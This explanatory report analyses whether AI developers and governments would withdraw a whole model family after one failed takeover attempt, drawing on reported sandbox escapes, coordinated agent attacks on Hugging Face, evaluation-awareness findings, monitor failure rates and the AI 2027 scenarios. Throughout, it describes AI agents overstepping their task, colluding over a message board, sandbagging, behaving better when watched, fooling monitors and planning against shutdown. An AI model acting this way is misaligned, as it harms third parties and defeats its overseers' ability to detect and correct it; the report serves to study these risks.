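# Whether developers and governments would withdraw a whole AI model family after one failed takeover attempt

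## What withdrawing a model family means, and what one attempt says about the rest

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run as many copies at once. One copy may write software while another answers a bank's customers and others work inside the company that built the model. AI safety researchers study the danger of a takeover, in which such a system gains power that people cannot take back. If one copy tried this and failed, the developer would have to decide what to do about the others. It could switch off every copy, and every related model, until someone showed that they were safe, or it could fix the weakness that the one copy had used and keep the rest running. Governments would also be involved, as regulators and as customers.

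No developer has yet had to choose whether to withdraw a model family after a takeover attempt, because nobody has caught a deployed model in a clear one. The available evidence comes from forecasts, lesser incidents and other industries. The choice depends on how much one copy's act reveals about the rest.

### Weights, instances, checkpoints and families

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Every copy of the model has the same weights. An instance is one running copy, with its own task, tools and past actions. Two instances can still act differently, partly because their circumstances differ and partly because models generate text with some randomness.

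Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints of the same model can differ a good deal. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 5 at several stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The tests scored biased reasoning, a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, from 1 (best) to 10. The average score fell from about 4.4 early in this training to about 1.7 late in it.

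A model family is a set of models that share a base model or much of their training, including later versions derived from one another. Post-training, the training that follows the base model, shapes much of the behaviour users see, and a developer can post-train one base model in several ways. Members of a family are therefore less alike than copies of one model, though how much less varies.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats it as an open question whether all copies of the same weights make up one agent. The copies might pursue a common goal, or each copy's goals might concern only itself, which would make them separate agents with no stake in one another's success. Copies that cooperate are more dangerous, but a developer deciding on withdrawal still has a problem if the copies have no interest in one another and each would attempt a takeover in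 the same position.

### What counts as a failed takeover attempt

In a failed takeover attempt, an AI system tries to gain lasting power that people could not revoke, but is stopped before it succeeds. Success would be a form of what the International AI Safety Report calls loss of control. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the report's term as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control.

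Much bad behaviour, including some serious incidents, falls short of a takeover attempt. In one incident that Anthropic examined, its model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise that should have had no internet access. The model reached the internet through a misconfiguration and published malicious code on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the code, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic classed this as misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend. But the company found no goal beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

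A model would be attempting a takeover if it copied its weights to outside servers so that nobody could shut it down. It would also be attempting one if it gave itself permanent control of the systems that train its successors, even if it only wanted to finish a task, because the definition depends on the power sought, whatever the motive. In practice, investigators may not be able to tell from the logs what an instance was trying to do. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

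### The possible responses, from narrowest to widest

*Deployment corrections* (2023) recommended that leading developers build the capacity to restrict a model after release if it proved dangerous, starting with measures as narrow as blocking particular users. When the fault may lie in the model itself, the options are roughly as follows.

1. End the run. The developer stops the one instance, cancels its credentials and leaves everything else alone.
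2. Patch the setting. This is a local patch, a fix aimed at the one instance, setting or weakness involved, while the model stays in use. It might close a network route or add safeguards, the protections around a model such as filters, monitoring and limits on what it can reach.
3. Roll back. Users move to an earlier version, which the developer believes does not have the fault.
4. Withdraw the model. All use ends, by customers and inside the company, until someone shows again that the model is safe, or for good.
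5. Withdraw the family. The same happens to every model with the same base or much of the same training, including versions not yet released.

Each step is more disruptive than the one before it but requires fewer assumptions about where the fault lies. A patch is enough if the setting was the whole problem. Anthropic believes, probably correctly, that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But it also wrote that Claude should behave well when other layers of protection fail, and a patch does not address that. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint makes sense if the fault appeared late in training. In the Opus 5 tests, biased reasoning decreased over training, so going back to an early checkpoint would have made it worse.

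A company can withdraw a model only partly, by cutting off its customers while still using the model for its own research. An instance doing that research may have more access to computing power and to the training of later models than any customer would give it. Withdrawal hardly applies to models whose weights anyone can download. *Deployment corrections* left these models out of its framework because the restrictions it discusses are largely unenforceable on them.

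### Why one copy's act is evidence about the others

Two instances with the same weights in exactly the same circumstances have the same chance of taking any given action. An attempt by one instance therefore shows that every copy has some chance of making an attempt in those circumstances. The instance that acted differs from the others only in its circumstances and its luck. If the circumstances were common and luck played little part, the other copies are about as dangerous as the one that acted.

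Repeated runs give some idea of how much a model's behaviour depends on chance. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise in four separate runs, and each time it mistook the same real company for its fictional target and attacked it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic simulated this kind of situation 150 times, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

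The 82% figure would probably be lower in a fixed environment, because the automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly, since it was a simulation. The figure measures behaviour under provocation and is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, the harmful behaviour appeared in too many runs to be blamed on one odd copy of the model.

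A single lucky run can also make a model look safer than it is. An internal Anthropic research model broke into outside systems during an exercise, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Ordinary errors show the same clustering. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent hands its work to another. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. These were mistakes by a small model, in a chain where the agents depended on each other, so the figure does not carry over to deliberate acts, but it does make it hard to treat copies as independent. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that instances can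 also share circumstances. Many work in the same code or read the same sites, and one may pick up bad behaviour from another. That seems to have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted 533 agents then active on a shared message board, over 90% of which joined in.

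The inference from one attempt gets weaker when it is extended to other models in the family. In the simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. In another set of tests, which a model could not complete without probing the boundary of its sandbox (the sealed environment it works in), Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Opus 4.8 provides a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic gave one variant of it extra training that encouraged reward hacking (earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend). In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs and ordinary Opus 4.8 in none. The two models share an origin, so the difference came from the later training.

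This weakens the case for withdrawing a whole family because of one member's act. One complication is that Mythos 5.1 may look better than it is. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models improved because of their training or because they noticed the test. If they improved because they noticed the test, the family members differ less than they appear to.

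A fault may also extend beyond one model family. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but they saw similar results in other companies' models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists training data and the pressures of the training process, along with shared weights, as reasons why agents go wrong together, and rival companies' models may well have similar training data and pressures. The family is a reasonable first guess at which other models have the fault, but it could easily be too wide or too narrow.

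### An illustrative calculation

How much we can infer about the rest of a model family from one attempt depends heavily on how many runs produced it. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose the attempt has only two possible explanations. With a shared disposition, the model makes one attempt per 10,000 comparable runs, and with a freak cause, such as an unusual combination of inputs, it makes one per 10 million. Before the incident, the developer gives the shared disposition a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9.

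Now suppose the developer catches one attempt in 1,000 runs. A shared disposition would produce exactly one attempt about 9% of the time, and a freak cause about 0.01% of the time, a ratio of roughly 900 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the shared disposition, or a probability of about 99%.

With more runs, the result depends on λ, the number of attempts the developer should expect to catch (runs × attempt rate × share detected). The chance of catching exactly one is close to λe^(−λ).

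| One attempt caught in | Share of attempts detected | Expected catches, shared disposition | Expected catches, freak cause | Probability of shared disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs | 100% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 99% |
| 1,000,000 runs | 100% | 100 | 0.1 | practically zero |
| 1,000,000 runs | 10% | 10 | 0.01 | about 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 runs | 1% | 1 | 0.001 | about 98% |

A shared disposition should produce about a hundred attempts in a million runs. If the developer detects every attempt, seeing only one nearly rules out a shared disposition. But if it catches only 1% of attempts, the same count is what it should expect to see from a shared disposition, with about ninety-nine other attempts undetected.

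The starting 10% is open to dispute, but someone who began at 1% would still reach about 90% in the case of 1,000 runs. A more serious weakness is that the calculation includes only two explanations. A shared disposition of one attempt per million runs would fit the second row very well. That row rules out a disposition as strong as one in 10,000, but at one in a million, a model that does a billion runs could still make a thousand attempts.

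### How much a quiet record is worth

Nobody knows the true detection rate, but it appears to be well below 100%. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It also ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. UK AISI treats its own counts of cheating by models as lower bounds. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

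Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a poor guide to the rate among comparable runs, because few of those runs can have combined an open route to the internet with a task that seemed to call for an attack. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem that a model may look safe in a small trial and still do something dangerous over billions of requests. Its method estimates how likely each request is to trigger the behaviour and extrapolates from the requests most likely to do so, which worked for up to a thousand times more requests than had been tested. Producing realistic examples of a rare behaviour on demand is harder. On *PosteriorBench* (2026), a test of methods for doing so, no earlier training method beat a simple baseline.

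All of this assumes that attempts arise more or less at random. A model might instead behave well for as long as misbehaving would fail, then turn on its developers once its chances look good. *Safety Cases* (2024) counts this among the hardest dangers to rule out. For such a model, the relevant runs are those where its chances looked good. If that was true of only 1,000 runs in the million, the other 999,000 quiet runs provide almost no evidence. The calculation is then the one in the table's first row, and the answer goes back to 99% even with perfect detection.

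It is unknown whether any current model waits in this way, but some behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a broader measure from Anthropic. In 43% of audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers' readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheating less under observation is very different from waiting for a chance to seize power, though both take some of the same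 ability. However, a model caught attempting a takeover has misjudged its chances at least once, which is some evidence against perfect patience.

### What else bears on the choice

A developer that got the inference right might still not act on it, for four reasons. Customers, governments and the developer itself may depend on the model so heavily that switching it off would do immediate and visible harm. Competitors would keep selling their models and could pull ahead. The incident would probably remain ambiguous for some time, since The Decoder reports that a full investigation of the kind the independent evaluator METR calls for could take weeks or months. Finally, the developer would usually write the first account of what happened, and because it would lose the most from a withdrawal, it would have a strong incentive to blame one instance.

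## Two forecasts of what a developer would do with a caught model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), written more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, is a month-by-month scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models take over most of its research. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it, and a committee votes on whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings, one for each result. In early 2026 the same forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario in which OpenBrain's rivals are closer behind.

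### The evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only inside the company. About 300,000 copies do AI research at roughly 50 times human speed, and copies also handle the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 began as a copy of its predecessor, Agent-3, and then received much more training, mostly rewarding success at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training rewarded honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions it could not separate honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it plans to build a successor that is loyal to itself.

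Carrying out that plan would be a takeover attempt, but OpenBrain's safety team has only indirect signs of the plan. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, which should make them worse at their work, the copies get better at some tasks in alignment research (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend). One explanation is that the model had been doing those tasks badly on purpose and the noise interfered. Probes that read the model's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while the model is working on something unrelated.

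The team also cites experiments on models that it deliberately made misaligned. These show that OpenBrain's training and tests would neither fix a hostile model nor detect it, but they don't show that Agent-4 is hostile. Both the probes and the tests in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour are prone to false alarms. Less worried colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure data centres.

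This is weaker evidence than a failed takeover attempt would provide, because nobody has caught Agent-4 trying to seize power. But it is stronger in another respect. The noise test and the probes examine the model itself, so the results apply to every copy and can't be blamed on one rogue instance. In a real incident, one copy's act would probably be vivid, but people would dispute whether the other copies would do the same. The Agent-4 story is therefore more useful for understanding how a company handles doubt and competition than for understanding the temptation to blame a single copy.

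A footnote in *AI 2027* considers a more blatant case, in which a misaligned model tries to escape its data centre. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a model probably wouldn't try this, because someone would eventually notice and the model would lose more than it gained. But they say they could be wrong, partly because getting caught might do the model little harm. With a competitor close behind, the company might give the remaining copies some hasty and ineffective retraining and carry on. This closely matches a local patch after a failed escape, though they don't say how likely it is.

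### The argument over stopping

The safety team first asks OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. OpenBrain would go back to using Agent-3, which would help design a weaker system that people could understand. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House, already nervous about OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee debates the suspicions about the model, although officials and the company had agreed two months earlier to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detected something suspicious.

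The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, so continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of takeover. Dependence is usually given as a reason to keep a model running, but here it is a reason to stop, because the more work the company hands to Agent-4, the more damage the model could do and the less anyone else could check.

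Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The government could prevent that only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and the opponents consider both far-fetched. OpenBrain's chief executive, who is pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and better monitoring for Agent-4 while work continues at almost full speed. This local patch has a political advantage because it sounds like a compromise.

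Both camps could reason well from the same anomalies and still disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anomalies are five times as likely if Agent-4 is misaligned as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a safety researcher who started at a 30% chance of misalignment moves to about 68%. An executive who started at 3% moves to about 13%, and can fairly say it is probably a false alarm. To bring the executive to 68%, the evidence would have to be about 70 times as likely under misalignment. A memo that convinces the safety team can therefore do little to change the minds of the people with the authority to act.

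A close rival makes this worse, because a committee member would need to think misalignment more likely before agreeing to stop, and there would be less time to find better evidence. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead and switches to a weaker model, so that its research runs at a fraction *f* of its rival's pace. The rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. A two-month lead lasts two months if research stops and four months if it continues at half the rival's pace. An investigation could take that long, so the company might lose its entire lead while finding out whether it had needed to stop.

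But the argument from competition assumes that if OpenBrain stays ahead by using Agent-4, the United States stays ahead. If Agent-4 is misaligned, the lead belongs to Agent-4, and rushing to protect it makes no sense. So the opponents can rely on the threat from DeepCent only if they believe that Agent-4 is probably safe, or that a DeepCent victory would be about as bad as a takeover by Agent-4.

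They could also say that stopping would only move the danger to China if DeepCent's model is misaligned too, as it is in one of the endings. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects its own model has the same fault, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. So even in this ending, where the American company slows down, the Chinese leadership gives in to wishful thinking and orders a patch, an alignment method that is supposed to be quick and to reduce performance only slightly.

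### The two endings

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick changes, including a little retraining and an edit to the document that sets out how the model should behave. The warning signs go away, but the fault remains. Agent-4 behaves more cautiously and designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Each week without an incident makes it harder to reopen the question, because the committee has already decided that things were probably fine.

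In October 2027, OpenBrain's narrow lead over DeepCent is an argument against stopping. By November, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind and China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders now treat their wider lead as a reason to continue. They ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees with them. In this ending, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

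In the second ending the vote is 6–4 the other way, but OpenBrain still does not switch Agent-4 off. It removes the shared memory that half a million instances had used to coordinate, so they have to message one another in English. The company brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who isolate checkpoints from previous weeks and ask each the same questions. The checkpoints' lies contradict one another, and from these the researchers work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work internally, which it planned to use to make its successor loyal to itself.

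OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only at that point. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that this was enough evidence for the company's leadership and would have been far more than enough for most people. *AI 2027* thus forecasts that a developer in a race would demand much stronger proof than an outsider would. The developer would also need a period of restricted use to gather that proof, and a model that was not clever enough to keep its story consistent.

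OpenBrain's next steps still fall well short of withdrawing the model family. It puts Agent-3 back to work, although Agent-4 started as a copy of Agent-3 and the scenario describes Agent-3 as misaligned too, though not hostile. The replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned because OpenBrain trained it in largely the same way, but it reasons in English, so people can read what it is planning. OpenBrain even uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, since research now moves so fast that people could hardly keep up without such help. The committee's decision covered only the internal use of Agent-4. It did not cover Agent-3-mini, a cheaper relative of Agent-3 that the public has been using since July. The outcome is closest to a rollback in which the company still makes some internal use of the withdrawn model.

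The rollback slows OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70 and Safer-1 manages only 20. By December the company has lost its lead. It recovers through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry. The President uses the law to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, against about 10% for DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is slowly pulling ahead again. A company that stopped without such help would have no reason to expect the same result.

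If two committee members changed their minds, one ending would become the other. Public pressure and the members' own fears decide the second vote, but both were also present before the first, so the set-up doesn't determine which ending follows. The order of writing gives a better idea of what Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected. They first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain carries on, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and added the other because they also wanted to show a more hopeful path from the same starting point. If we had to take a single prediction from *AI 2027*, it would be that the company patches the model and keeps using it, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that slowing down is the better choice.

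### A second scenario with closer rivals

By the start of 2026, several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, which made a story about one dominant developer look less realistic. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only a month behind.

By the formula above, a company that stops research completely now loses its lead in one month instead of two, and one that continues at half its rivals' pace loses it in two months instead of four. That leaves hardly any time to interrogate a model's checkpoints and catch them contradicting one another. But the nearest rivals are now in the same country, so the US government could order all three companies to pause together, which it can't do with DeepCent. Whether closer competition makes a withdrawal less likely would depend a good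 deal on whether the company or the government decides.

The second scenario also differs from the first in doubting that Agent-4 would accept being shut down. This is a reasonable worry about the slowdown ending, because Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity and plays a large part in its daily operations. The committee therefore has to agree on restrictions and apply them before the model can find out and respond. Waiting for proof strong enough to convince the developer's leaders also gives the model more time to prepare. The problem is much less serious with a weaker model that has just tried something and failed. This is one reason to expect that people would have more choice after an early incident than OpenBrain has.

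### How much a written scenario can show

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the main decision-makers, and on comments from more than 100 people. They describe the story after 2026, which includes the decision about Agent-4, as much less grounded than the part before it. One of them also wrote a scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated several developments, including export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. This good record is mostly in predicting technology and policy trends, so it is little evidence of how well they can predict the votes of a ten-person committee.

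A scenario can't show how often companies would keep using a caught model, because its writers choose how strong the evidence is and how far behind the rival is. Each added detail also makes the story easier to picture and less likely to come true as written. Writing one does, however, require specifying who decides and what they would use instead of the model. Anyone who expects a developer to withdraw a model family has to say what would do its work in the meantime, and in *AI 2027* that is another member of the family.

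The story also leaves out one of the main pressures on a real developer. Only OpenBrain uses Agent-4, so when the company restricts it, no hospital, bank or ministry loses a service and OpenBrain loses no revenue. The developer of a widely used model would have to weigh those losses as well as everything the committee discusses. Customers who had just read about a takeover attempt might want to leave anyway, which could push the developer towards withdrawing the model, but we can't tell from the scenario which pressure would be stronger.

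### What happened when people played it out

Tabletop exercises avoid one weakness of a written scenario, because the person who designs the situation does not also decide how everyone reacts. Exercises based on *AI 2027* would be the most relevant, but nobody seems to have published a tally of how they ended. Adler describes one of them in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took roles such as the US President and his chief of staff, and one person stood in for the whole AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, and the roll made it put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

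The dice make the exercise useless for estimating how likely misalignment is, though it wasn't intended for that. It could in principle show how often the other players switch off an AI they have begun to suspect, if someone recorded enough games. Even then, the players would be people who chose to spend an afternoon thinking about AI risk, and none of them would lose a job or a contract by switching the AI off.

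The US research organisation RAND has published more about its own exercises. Girven, a member of the team that runs them, counts 52 runs across nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, and says they are meant for preparedness, not prediction. The scenario closest to a caught model is called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it, which began in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the senior national security officials who advise the President.

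In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading around the world. The agents have already got much further than they would in a failed takeover attempt. No developer has them in its data centre, so the players never have to decide whether to withdraw a model and the rest of its family.

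The players' choices are still partly relevant, because they depended heavily on whom the players blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, whereas an attack by a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. They also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional before choosing a response. After a takeover attempt, officials would probably spend the first days on similar questions, such as whether a hacker or a careless user had caused the model's behavior. That would give a developer that preferred a narrow explanation time to offer one.

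Players in all four runs tried to shut down systems that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They asked for ways to turn off the riskiest machines and leave the others running, partly because they worried about how emergency measures would affect the wider economy and society. But uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive and disruptive action. If real officials behaved like this, the case for a wide withdrawal would be strongest in the first days, when nobody could rule out a second attempt, and would weaken with each day that passed without one.

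In every run, with rogue agents loose around the world, at least some players also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted plans to develop and deploy it quickly. OpenBrain depends on its models in the same way, but these players were officials and analysts with no product to sell. Smith and colleagues report themes from the discussions rather than votes, so we can't say how many of the 50 held this view.

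The European exercises come closer to the relationship between a government and a developer. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The model was doing what its users asked, so the scenario did not involve misalignment. But the government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it, and acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset.

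The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. Because nobody had agreed in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, they also spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Both problems would probably be worse after a takeover attempt, which is harder to interpret than a wave of cyberattacks. In the second half of each session, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights anyone could download. Restricting FlowGPT would then no longer keep its abilities away from the criminals, so the officials lost the leverage they had in the first half.

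## OpenAI, July 2026: which models were shut down and which stayed in service

In July 2026, OpenAI faced a smaller, real version of OpenBrain's decision when it found that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face and then into OpenAI's own research systems. Three models took part. OpenAI shut down the first along with its whole family and kept selling the second. The third was a relative of Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, which went on sale about six weeks later.

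The agents were mostly trying to get the answers to a test, and none of what they did was a takeover attempt. Within a day of the alert that exposed them, OpenAI removed the administrator accounts the agents had created. But the company still had to decide how much one model's behaviour should count against other models, while customers were paying for one of the models involved.

### The incident

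The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access. It also switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, traces it to May 12, when an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The notes grew into a message board. By late May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that it did not have to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal server and it failed. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points, and resumed its hacking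 tests on July 7.

This local patch worked for about a day, and agents were on the internet again on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the message board during the period it investigated, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack.

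On July 19, activity inside OpenAI's research systems set off another alert. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later, and by then agents had administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

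The leaders who handled the server failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although another team had seen agents using it in May. They thought the problem was a weakness in a server, and a patch was a reasonable response to that. A developer might make the same mistake after the first signs of a takeover attempt if one team saw the model's behaviour and another repaired the damage.

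### The research model and its family

A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1, or IM1. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship product at the time, and only a small number of employees used it. OpenAI had trained it to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents.

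On July 19 and 20, OpenAI's responders stopped the ExploitGym runs, blocked new ones, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. By July 23 the company had reports that all work using IM1's model family had stopped, and it had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to IM1 and models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the family, a little-used one that the earlier sweep had missed.

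OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies it could find elsewhere and began changing the encryption keys. It had withdrawn the whole family, the widest response available, within ten days of the alert. The shutdown may not be permanent, because OpenAI kept the weights and the technical report sets conditions for bringing models back one workload at a time.

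The missed checkpoint shows that a developer can overlook a model when it shuts down a family. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) told the public that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the research prototype. The next day, it found a related model that it had not shut down. The statement may have been accurate, since it covered only the prototype. But OpenAI found this last known member six days after the family had supposedly stopped running, even though few people used these models and OpenAI ran them on research systems it controlled. A commercial family would probably have more versions in more places. Even a willing developer would need a complete list of them before it could withdraw the family.

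### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, presents Sol as the new flagship in a family of three, with the cheaper Terra and the faster Luna. Agents had regained internet access the day before. On July 21, OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, implicating a product it had introduced less than two weeks earlier.

That first statement named Sol ahead of the research model. The technical report describes a smaller but not trivial role for Sol. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, then tried and failed to get further into the system. Another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows of data. Sol agents also used the message board.

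OpenAI kept the commercial version on sale. Its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives test scores for new versions of Sol and Luna, so work on the product continued. On September 1, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) still described Sol as the company's current frontier model.

Neither the technical report nor the accompanying post describes any discussion of withdrawing Sol, so we have to infer why OpenAI didn't withdraw it from how the company compares the test with the product. Its main point is that the Sol agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards and without classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI later found that the classifiers would have flagged the riskiest answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. It also tried auto-review, a mode of its coding product Codex in which a second model checks risky actions before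 they go ahead. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

These are fair reasons to think that a customer's copy of Sol was much less likely to attack anyone. But OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers, which suggests that some of them work without it. More importantly, these reasons concern what surrounds the model. The technical report describes the difference between the two versions of Sol as one of configuration, and if that is the whole difference, they have the same weights. In that case, customers were using a model that would break into another company's servers if it had the wrong task, the wrong instructions and enough encouragement from other agents. OpenAI was relying on its safeguards to prevent that combination.

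### What the 100-fold finding does not test

OpenAI's best evidence for keeping Sol comes from a test it built after the incident, which measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the simple instructions it uses when evaluating research models with its production setup, which combines a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's request) and a harness (software that connects the model to its tools). With the production setup, the tendency to attack could fall more than 100-fold.

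The technical report gives this result twice. It describes the production setup as ChatGPT's the first time and as Codex's the second, where OpenAI also calls the experiments preliminary. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* repeats the ChatGPT version without mentioning that the experiments are preliminary.

An explicit instruction to stay within bounds could plausibly have a large effect. In July, some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, and a few refused to take part. Such an instruction could easily lead a model that already expresses doubts to refuse.

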